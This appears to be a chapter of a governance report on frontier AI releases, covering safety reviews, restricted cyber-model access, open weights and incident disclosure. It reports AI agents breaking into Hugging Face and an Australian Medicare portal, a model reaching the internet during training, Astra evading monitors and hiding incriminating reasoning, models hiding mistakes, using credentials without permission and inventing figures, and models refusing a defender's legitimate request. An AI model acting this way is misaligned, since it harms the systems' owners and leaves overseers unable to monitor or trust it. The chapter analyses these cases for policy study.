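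Researchers had proposed safety cases for AI mainly to justify deployment, though *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also mentioned development and internal use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie each case to a given context, so a case for M as a chatbot does not carry over to M as an agent with access to the company's code. A requirement for a safety case is harder to meet when it applies to training, because the model changes during the run and may gain a skill the argument assumed it lacked.

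The September incident shows how the assumptions in a safety case can be checked against what happened. OpenAI's safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, and the second roughly held, since an alert did reach a reviewer. But the alert did not lead anyone to stop the run quickly, and the quoted version of the safety case did not mention the assumption that it would.

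Because the company had written down its assumptions, it could see that other runs might depend on the same false one, which made a wider pause easier to justify. Without a written case, staff could have blamed the incident on one badly behaved agent. But a safety case is only as good as its list of assumptions, and the people who want the run to continue usually write that list. Outsiders could help by looking for missing assumptions. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI described its first agreements with independent assessors in November as complementing its safety cases.

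By November the company also said that a model needed a safety review to move from research to internal deployment and from there to release. Internal deployment is a large step because employees can then connect the model to the wider internet and to the company's messages and code, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that these decisions "may" go to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee, which leaves unclear which ones do. If staff can approve M for internal use without the group, the group could first formally review the model after thousands of employees have worked with it for weeks.

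### Skipped and hurried reviews

A review can also fail because nobody asks for it. In late 2022 Microsoft ran tests in India of a version of Bing that used an early form of GPT-4. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve such tests in advance. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that he had heard the tests went ahead without approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had involved GPT-4. After the article appeared, it confirmed that small tests had included an early version of the model and that the board had reviewed them only afterwards.

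OpenAI's directors didn't learn of this through the procedure either. An employee told one of them just after a long board meeting at which Altman had not raised it, according to an account The Wall Street Journal published in 2025. The rules required the safety board's approval, but no technical control enforced it, so engineers at a partner company that already had the model could release it to users without approval. The case is consistent with Mira Murati's later testimony that Altman had wrongly told her the lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the same kind of review. Both accounts come from people who had fallen out with OpenAI or Altman, but Microsoft's admission supports the main facts of the India case.

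More often, the review takes place but is given too little time. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI staff had about a week for the main tests of catastrophic risk before GPT-4o's release that May, and that the company had sent out invitations to the launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions later reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of preparedness, answered that automation had let the company strike "a good balance".

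He may be right about routine tests, since a computer can put thousands of questions to M overnight. A computer helps less when a result is surprising, because an expert has to spend time working out whether M lacks a skill or merely failed to show it. If the launch date is fixed, investigating any such result means asking for a delay. The advisory group then has to decide with incomplete evidence after marketing has begun. A deadline doesn't always lead to a release, though. In the GPT-6.1 Astra case, OpenAI withheld the model even though the conference was a day away.

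### Tests and rules that the developer writes

The developer chooses the tests as well as the release date. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, for example, reports that the model set off about half as many serious warnings as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, and presents this as part of the evidence that the model was better aligned. *GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong critique of the system card, objects that mundane tasks cannot support that conclusion, and that a company which means "better on the evals" should say so.

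The objection is fair, since a model may behave well in ordinary work and badly when the stakes are high or the task is impossible. But tests written by the developer have some value. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because of bad results on its own alignment tests, three weeks after the same kind of test had given favourable results for GPT-6 Astra. A company that only wanted to reassure itself could have dropped the tests or explained the results away. Outsiders still can't rule out a failing that none of the tests covered.

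A developer can also change the thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues note that in established risk management, organisations set their criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before anyone has measured the risk. Frontier developers have several times revised theirs when a model was close to a threshold. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices to create known biological threats, which would have put them in the High risk category. In April it revised its framework, a change that Fortune (2025) summarised as ending the promise not to release anything above "medium" risk.

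OpenAI's 2023 rule applied to a model's score after safeguards, so the company could already have released a dangerous model if safeguards brought its score down to medium. Since 2025, such a model keeps its High label and leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, so in practice staff no longer have to show that a protected model would score lower on a defined scale. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and left it to its terms of service and monitoring. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, criticised the removal of risk areas and warned readers not to rely on the company's list of changes, because it was incomplete.

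Anthropic made a similar change the following month. Eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under stricter protections, it narrowed the security standard those protections had to meet. The standard no longer covered theft by employees who already had access to systems that handle the model's weights. The old standard may have been unrealistic, since few companies could stop such a thief, but Anthropic narrowed it only shortly before having to meet it.

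Some revisions near a threshold are reasonable, because the first real case often exposes a badly written rule. Two useful tests are whether the new text is looser and whether the company applies it to the model that prompted the change. In August 2026, when Astra was close to Critical, OpenAI said it would revise its framework again. Two weeks later it judged Astra under the existing text, and the changes it described were mostly additional requirements. OpenAI's April 2025 revision loosened the wording and took effect before any model had officially reached High. The first model to reach High did so three months later and was released under the new rule.

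## Open weights, staged release and restricted access

Safety frameworks mainly cover whether a developer may release a model, and they leave the developer much more freedom to decide how widely to release it. OpenAI first made the extent of release a public issue in 2019, four years before it had a framework.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a few lines of text with several plausible paragraphs. It published a paper and the weights of a small version with 124 million parameters. It held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model on 5 November.

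No law or company policy set a level of danger at which GPT-2 had to be withheld, so OpenAI's leaders used their own judgement. OpenAI said it was not sure its decision was right. It wanted to give others time to study the model, and it also wanted to start a debate about what AI researchers should publish.

The delay produced research, which OpenAI reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Irene Solaiman, who later devised the six-level scale of access, led the report. Readers in a Cornell University study gave text from the full GPT-2 model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.07 for the version released in May. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely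 on alone. OpenAI said it published the full model partly because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Critics thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to attract attention, and academics complained that they could not check claims about a model they could not run. The restriction also did not stop others from releasing a similar model. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published a model of the same size that they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

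When little misuse is found during a staged release, it's normally unclear whether the model is harmless or the delay worked. In this case, a copy of GPT-2 had been public for more than ten weeks when OpenAI published the original, which makes it more likely that the model was fairly harmless. OpenAI also gave up little by waiting, since it had no product to sell, and the publicity came a few months before Microsoft invested $1 billion. GPT-2 therefore shows that a developer can release a model in stages and learn something from each stage, but it's weak evidence that a developer will do so when it has a lot to lose by waiting.

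### Meta's changes of policy

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone posted the weights on a public forum. A company that shares weights with selected users depends on every one of them not to leak them. Starting with Llama 2, released that July, Meta let almost anyone download the weights and use them commercially.

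Mark Zuckerberg explained the commercial reasons for this policy in an essay in July 2024. Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving a model away did not undercut its revenue, and wide use of Llama made it less likely that a competitor would control the technology Meta's products depend on. He had already said in an interview that Meta would stop publishing weights if a change in a model's abilities made doing so irresponsible.

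In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the successor to Llama, without its weights. Four months later it returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a model that can run on a laptop. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, and Meta trained it to imitate the larger Muse, a technique called distillation. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomed its Apache 2.0 licence as an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that Meta also promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

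Zuckerberg published a long essay on the same day. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (Nolan, 2026) describes his complaint that American restrictions benefit foreign laboratories. Zuckerberg also set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had lobbied the government for help against competitors who distil their models on a large scale.

Opening Glimmer is easy to defend on safety grounds because Chinese developers had already published the weights of much larger models, but opening Muse Spark 1.2 is harder to defend. The commercial case is strong for both, since a company that trails the leaders loses few sales by publishing its weights and can win back developers who have moved to other models. If Meta took the lead, the same reasoning would favour closing its models again. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so he needed nobody's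 consent for these changes and would need none for another. If he changes his mind again, developers who build on Meta's models can keep the weights they already have.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began widely using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. According to the model's system card, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment beforehand. It was the company's first such review before internal use, held because Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's own systems.

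Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Instead, it offered access to twelve launch partners, including itself, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anyone who can find such flaws can repair or exploit them, and Anthropic wanted to give those repairing them a head start.

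Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this, and it judged that catastrophic risks remained low in the areas the policy covers. Management was therefore stricter than its own rules required, only six weeks after it had loosened them. Anthropic's account of the release decision doesn't mention the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Either may have encouraged the decision, but the published record contains no evidence that they did.

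Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model for two months, offered participants in the restricted release up to $100 million in free use, and by Amodei's account probably lost much of its lead. But a company interested only in money would also have feared being the supplier behind a wave of cyberattacks, and it might have lacked the computers to serve everyone. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* relays a report that government officials thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Anthropic told Axios that computing power was "not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). Mythos does better on the commercial test than GPT-2 did, though *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* finds the same mixture of alarm and promotion in both launches.

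On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos-class model for the general public. It blocks high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology and passes them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Selected organisations could use Mythos 5, the successor to the preview, without those blocks.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI had a similar arrangement ready when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. Its Daybreak programme has two tiers for security specialists. Daybreak Blue offers general models for defensive work, with fewer safeguards, and Daybreak Red offers models trained to find and exploit flaws.

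The tiers differ greatly. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed a set of advanced requests, such as getting past a login or building a chain of exploits. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 per cent for ordinary users and 2 per cent for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model for Red users, completed 95 per cent. Removing the filters around the general model made little difference because the model itself still refused.

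OpenAI announced on 1 September that only a small group of testers would at first have Astra's most advanced cyber functions. Two days later it released the rest. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in Daybreak got access first and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers would follow "in the coming days". The release was staged in form, but OpenAI announced the second stage before it could learn anything from the first, whereas GPT-2's stages lasted about three months each.

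OpenAI based the decision to release Astra on the tests and safeguards that its framework requires for a Critical model. It disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, because the model had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released the model anyway, citing better behaviour on other tests and monitoring of every task in which the model uses tools.

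Restricting access to the cyber functions may have cost OpenAI nothing, although it lost sales by delaying the release for some weeks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reports that the company considers cyber defence sales a critical source of revenue and a priority for its new chief revenue officer. Customers who want the restricted functions have to apply, accept monitoring and pay, so the restriction also creates a premium product.

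On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, which it also rated Critical. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that selected Red customers got it first and that all approved Red customers would follow over the coming weeks. Security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were already using it. By OpenAI's count, it left its permitted scope in 0.07 per cent of test runs when it had no extra safety instructions, compared with 5.51 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Outsiders have verified little of this so far. The figure also doesn't measure the risk of misuse. A model that never exceeds its instructions can still do great harm if a vetted customer is dishonest or a thief gets into the customer's account, so OpenAI by default accepts automated requests only from approved networks.

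### Similar choices under different structures

A committee of OpenAI's foundation can halt a release, while a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. Yet both companies sold a filtered model to the public and reserved the most dangerous cyber capabilities for customers they had vetted.

In April, while Anthropic was restricting Mythos to a few dozen organisations, OpenAI widened access to its security model GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of developers, according to Neowin. A month later, OpenAI offered the more capable GPT-5.5-Cyber only as a limited preview for people protecting critical infrastructure. Anthropic widened access in June, once it had filters good enough for a public version. Neither company changed its structure in those months, so structure can't explain these changes in access.

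Shared circumstances explain more of it. The two companies sell to the same customers, deal with the same government and watch each other closely. Each also had to decide how to release a skill that was valuable to defenders and dangerous in the hands of criminals, which makes selective access attractive whether a company is motivated by caution or profit. OpenAI did not mention its Safety and Security Committee when it announced Astra's rating and access limits, just as Anthropic did not mention its trust.

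Structure may still have some influence. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a public mission and large safety teams, which may have produced their shared caution even if the legal details made no difference. Structure might also affect how good the safeguards must be rather than the form of release. The most useful comparison would be with a developer that has an equally capable cyber model but no public mission. If that developer also restricted access, commercial interest would be enough to explain all three decisions. If it published the weights or sold the full model to anyone, the missions of OpenAI and Anthropic would look more important.

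### Choosing the privileged users

Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview at launch. Its partners included Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase (the only bank it named), Amazon and Google. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, and Google also competes with it. Choosing such partners made sense because a flaw in Apple's or Google's software affects far more people than one in a small company's product. But the partners also got early access to a technology that their competitors could not buy.

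Other organisations spent the next two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) relays a report that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access, citing security. Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, after what it described as close collaboration with the government.

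This time Anthropic published a criterion for choosing partners. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on each new partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners came from more than 15 countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those with access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) notes that Anthropic declined to name the new participants. OpenAI also declined to name Astra's first testers. Secrecy may protect these organisations from thieves who want their access, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the companies followed their own criteria or favoured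 investors and large customers.

By October both companies had programmes with published conditions, to which anyone eligible could apply.

| Programme and tier | Main uses | Who can get access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations, with up to 75 users each |
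| Anthropic, Specialized Access | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations, with up to 25 users each |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Defensive work with general models | Approved organisations and individuals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced research with special cyber models | Approved organisations and individuals |

Written rules are a clear improvement on lobbying. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a security firm that wants Red Team Access can qualify with a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without one can show a year of registered business, two certified testers and a recent piece of work. Anthropic aims to answer requests for Defense Access within two days, and rejected applicants can try again after seven days. It reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, which could put a foreign electricity company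 in an awkward position. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Some customers can now benefit from the strongest models without using them directly. In August Anthropic began letting business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because a user who only receives a repair cannot steer the model towards an attack. With this method, which users get privileged access matters less, but it only works for tasks the developer has anticipated.

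OpenAI has tried to reduce the advantage of rich customers. Its *Daybreak* offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months. Local governments, community banks, nonprofits and volunteer software maintainers can register for it, but OpenAI still decides who receives it. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for large cybersecurity projects of this kind. Such a body could also choose the users, and it would have less reason than a company to favour valuable customers.

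### The unilateralist's curse

Selective access to dangerous skills protects the public only while no other developer offers the same skills to everyone. Suppose that five developers each finish a model like M, and that publishing the weights of any one of them would do more harm than good. Each developer studies the question honestly but has a 10 per cent chance of getting it wrong and publishing. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or about 59 per cent. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore

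1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41, or about 41 per cent.

When any one actor can take a step that affects everyone, the step will be taken if even the most optimistic actor alone favours it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. If each of ten developers independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly releasing a model, the chance that at least one will do so is 65 per cent. With five developers, each would have to cut its own error rate to about 2 per cent to keep the combined risk at 10 per cent.

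Something like this happened with GPT-2. In 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built a copy of the model but decided not to publish it after talking to OpenAI and others. His restraint made little difference, because Gokaslan and Cohen published their own copy a couple of months later. They argued that many others could do the same and that researchers needed such models to learn to detect machine-written text. The people most optimistic about publishing therefore decided the outcome, and as far as anyone can tell they were right.

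The assumption most open to challenge is that developers' errors are independent. Developers run similar tests and read the same research, so they will often make the same mistakes. If their errors coincided perfectly, the risk would stay at 10 per cent however many developers there were, so the true figure presumably lies between 10 per cent and the figure calculated by assuming independence. The example also assumes that developers differ only by chance, but those that trail the leaders have the most to gain from publishing, which gives them a reason to be optimistic about the danger.

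Bostrom and his colleagues proposed that actors in this position should give weight to the others' judgement, even when they are confident in their own. If the five developers agreed to publish only when at least three of them favoured it, the chance of a wrong release would fall to about 0.9 per cent. Competition law makes such agreements difficult, and rivals may not trust each other's reports. A developer can still apply the idea alone. If it is the only one that wants to publish a model of this kind, and the others have seen the same evidence, it should suspect that it is mistaken.

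The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. Suppose any one of five bodies can block a beneficial release, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly doing so. The public then has a 41 per cent chance of losing the benefit. Giving more bodies a veto therefore makes harmful releases less likely but also blocks more beneficial ones. Extra vetoes are easiest to justify for decisions that nobody can reverse, such as publishing weights.

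### The case for open weights

Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 is the best recent argument for open weights. When OpenAI's agents attacked the company, it tried to use Anthropic's models to defend itself, but the models refused to help. Forlini reports that it turned to an open Chinese model, which it could use without anyone's approval. Customers who depend on a developer's computers can also lose access to a model suddenly. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users after a government directive. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes the frustration this caused in the security industry.

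Defenders of open weights also object to the power that restricted access gives a few companies. These companies learn about the flaws in everyone's software first and decide who else may look for them. Researchers who want to study a model's faults need permission from the company with the most to lose from their findings. Publishing the weights removes this dependence, though only for those with enough computing power to run the model.

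The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports a complaint from security researchers that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. This is a good argument for giving defenders more generous access but a poor one for publishing more weights, since attackers have those models only because a developer published them. Each further release would help attackers as well as defenders, and defenders could get most of that help through vetted access.

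One compromise is to restrict the strongest models at first and publish their weights later, once defenders have had time to prepare. That time may be short, because Anthropic estimated in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Much of it could pass before developers repair the flaws already found. Anthropic's first partners discovered more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, and the company said that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. OpenAI's project for open-source software has found 1,885 possible problems, and maintainers have accepted 458 repairs so far. Some of the remaining findings may be duplicates or mistakes, but the gap suggests that a few months' head start is not enough.

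Delaying the release of a model's weights reduces some dangers more than others. If the model could help attackers exploit software flaws, defenders gain from each month of delay, because a software company can repair a flaw and send the repair to millions of computers. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a delay would allow time to stockpile vaccines or improve the detection of outbreaks, but these measures take years and protect people less completely. A year's delay would therefore prevent much less of the harm.

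## Publishing research, safety findings and incidents

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still publish how it built the model, what its tests found and what the model did wrong. Managers have different reasons to withhold each of these. A paper on a training method may help rivals catch up, an unfavourable finding may embarrass the company or alarm the public, and an incident report may lead to investigations and lawsuits.

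### Research that helps rivals

In 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer, the network design that OpenAI then used for its GPT models. By 2025 Google DeepMind had made such work much harder to publish. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of a Financial Times report of 1 April, describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and a rule that researchers need several approvals before they publish. The embargo covers work the company considers strategic, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. One current researcher told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use ..."

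Google DeepMind replied that its new rules preserved its teams' ability to publish. Both accounts can be true, since teams can still publish a paper after a six-month delay. But if the leading American developers are often only a few months apart, as Amodei estimates, that delay is long enough to protect most of a lead.

Outsiders lose out when DeepMind withholds research. More than 2 million researchers have used its AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the head of a European start-up predicted that the rules would stifle innovation, though start-ups also have an interest in free research from richer companies. Secrecy can also benefit the public. Delaying publication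 of a method that mainly makes models more capable slows the race that Amodei wants to slow, whatever the company's motive. The case for delay is much weaker for a method that makes models safer, but many methods improve both capability and safety.

The most serious allegation is that DeepMind withheld papers that would not have revealed any methods. According to Sherwood News, researchers said the company had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If so, managers used a review that could protect trade secrets to suppress unwelcome results as well. The Financial Times relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who would know which papers the company stopped but not always why, and reviewers may have rejected some papers because they were weak.

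Control over publication has probably moved closer to Google's product managers since then. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis handed the daily running of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, who reports directly to Sundar Pichai. Employees told Fortune (2026) that the change shifted power back to Google's headquarters.

### Findings that embarrass the company

OpenAI faced a similar allegation about its economists. Wired reported in December 2025 that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's potential harms, such as job losses. Wired cited four people close to the matter, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). At least two employees had reportedly left over the issue. One of them, Tom Cunningham, had complained that the team was turning into a "de facto advocacy arm" of the company.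 He now works at METR, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* adds that OpenAI allegedly preferred to publicise favourable results, such as an estimate that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

OpenAI answered that it had only widened the economic research team's scope. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should discuss hard subjects but, because it puts AI into the world, must also work on solutions. That position is coherent, but it also gives managers a reason to hold back any bad finding until they have a solution to announce with it.

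Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research, had already complained when he left in October 2024 that it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. Fortune (2024) reports that the company then broke up his team and moved its economists under a new chief economist. It also reports that Altman had once rebuked Helen Toner, then a director whose job included overseeing him, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI. A single personal quarrel is a less likely explanation for three complaints from people in different roles, but all three had fallen out with the company or left it. A finished study that managers had refused to release would be much stronger evidence.

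Developers have promised to publish system cards even when the results are unflattering, which should make the cards harder to suppress. Yet Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one. Fortune (2025) called this an apparent violation of the company's promises to the US government and international bodies. A spokesperson said on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that the report was "forthcoming", but a week later Google still had not published it. An AI governance expert called the report it eventually published "meager", according to a Fortune headline of 17 April.

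OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI published a card for Grok 4 only in August 2025, more than a month after the release. People had to decide whether to use the models before they could read about the risks, and the companies faced few consequences beyond some bad press. These delays do not prove that any company was hiding bad results, and staff may have been short of time.

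### The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company established only on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers, so its managers presumably knew by then. OpenAI disclosed its role in July and published a detailed account on 26 August, alongside outside reports by the research groups METR and Redwood. The delay in identifying the agents arose because OpenAI's engineers had missed warning signs since May. California's attorney general cites those missed signs in a lawsuit against the company, described in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

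OpenAI then searched its older records for similar cases and found that an agent had entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The agent, an experimental model, was looking for figures on medical spending and accessed non-public files. OpenAI and the Australian government have found no evidence that it reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs much of what followed from emails that the government released in November.

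| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, inform Australia's signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline |
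| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |

OpenAI sent the email 84 days after the access. It had apparently not noticed the access for the first 55 days, and for the remaining 29 it knew but told nobody affected. Kwon told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The notice was unreliable despite the delay. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had no evidence the model had accessed credentials, but its later public statement, carried in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

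Kwon said staff had treated the matter as technical and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This suggests that security staff, rather than executives, chose whom to tell. Altman did not mention the incident when he met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September, according to Marles's account in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Either nobody had told the chief executive that his company's model had broken into a government system, or he knew and did not mention it.

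The Australian government contributed to the last two weeks of delay. Its officials first rated the incident low-impact, and the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Some of that caution was sensible, because announcing a flaw before anyone has fixed it helps other attackers. But the portal was offline by 15 September, nine days before the announcement.

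Kwon agreed at the hearing that the access might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. The disclosure therefore does fairly well on the commercial test, because OpenAI reported something embarrassing that the victim had not detected. A purely commercial company might still have done the same, since staff could leak the story and a cover-up would look far worse. OpenAI is also involved in building a large data centre near Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, and needs Australia's goodwill.

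### OpenAI's rules for reporting incidents

In early September, after press reports of other misbehaving agents, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, six days after it emailed Services Australia. Under the framework, any employee may flag a case, and safety and alignment staff decide whether to disclose it. Simple cases should appear within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*.

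OpenAI also published six incidents that day, including one in which a model hid its mistakes and another in which a model used a credential without permission and then invented the figures it could not find. According to the dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, the company had discovered at least three of the six on 25 May, 16 weeks earlier. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI admitted its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often waited to collect several cases into one report. Under the new deadlines, OpenAI would have published such cases much sooner.

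They would not have helped Australia, because complex cases, particularly those that affect outsiders, go on a slower track with no fixed timetable. For these cases, OpenAI promised only an initial notice "as soon as possible". OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have belonged on this track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests that the same track explains why the Medicare case was missing from the six.

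OpenAI could have told the victim first and waited to tell the public until the problem was fixed. A victim needs to know right away, even if many facts are missing, because it may have to close a system or look for further damage. By October OpenAI had adopted roughly this practice. Kwon told the inquiry that the company would now notify those affected before it fully understood a case, and that it had alerted the state of New South Wales to another incident within 48 hours.

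Companies with different governance structures from OpenAI's also report incidents late. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had disclosed incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, and the industry had no common standard.

### What developers should disclose about internal deployment

Incident reports reach outsiders only after something has gone wrong. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers also regularly publish information about the models they use in-house. The researchers sort this information into four categories and weigh the risks of each.

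| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Main risks | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on AI research tasks; their share of the company's computing | Rivals learn the research strategy and may speed up | Inform auditors and regulators first; publish later or in summary |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human steering | Rivals learn working methods; high autonomy attracts scrutiny | Publish only the kinds of task; share details privately |
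| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other safeguards; results of attempts to defeat them | Attackers or misaligned models learn how to evade the safeguards | Redact the public version; send the rest through secure channels |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how staff report problems and how the company responds | Readers see weak procedures; other companies use them to excuse their own | Publish summaries; allow confidential outside reviews |

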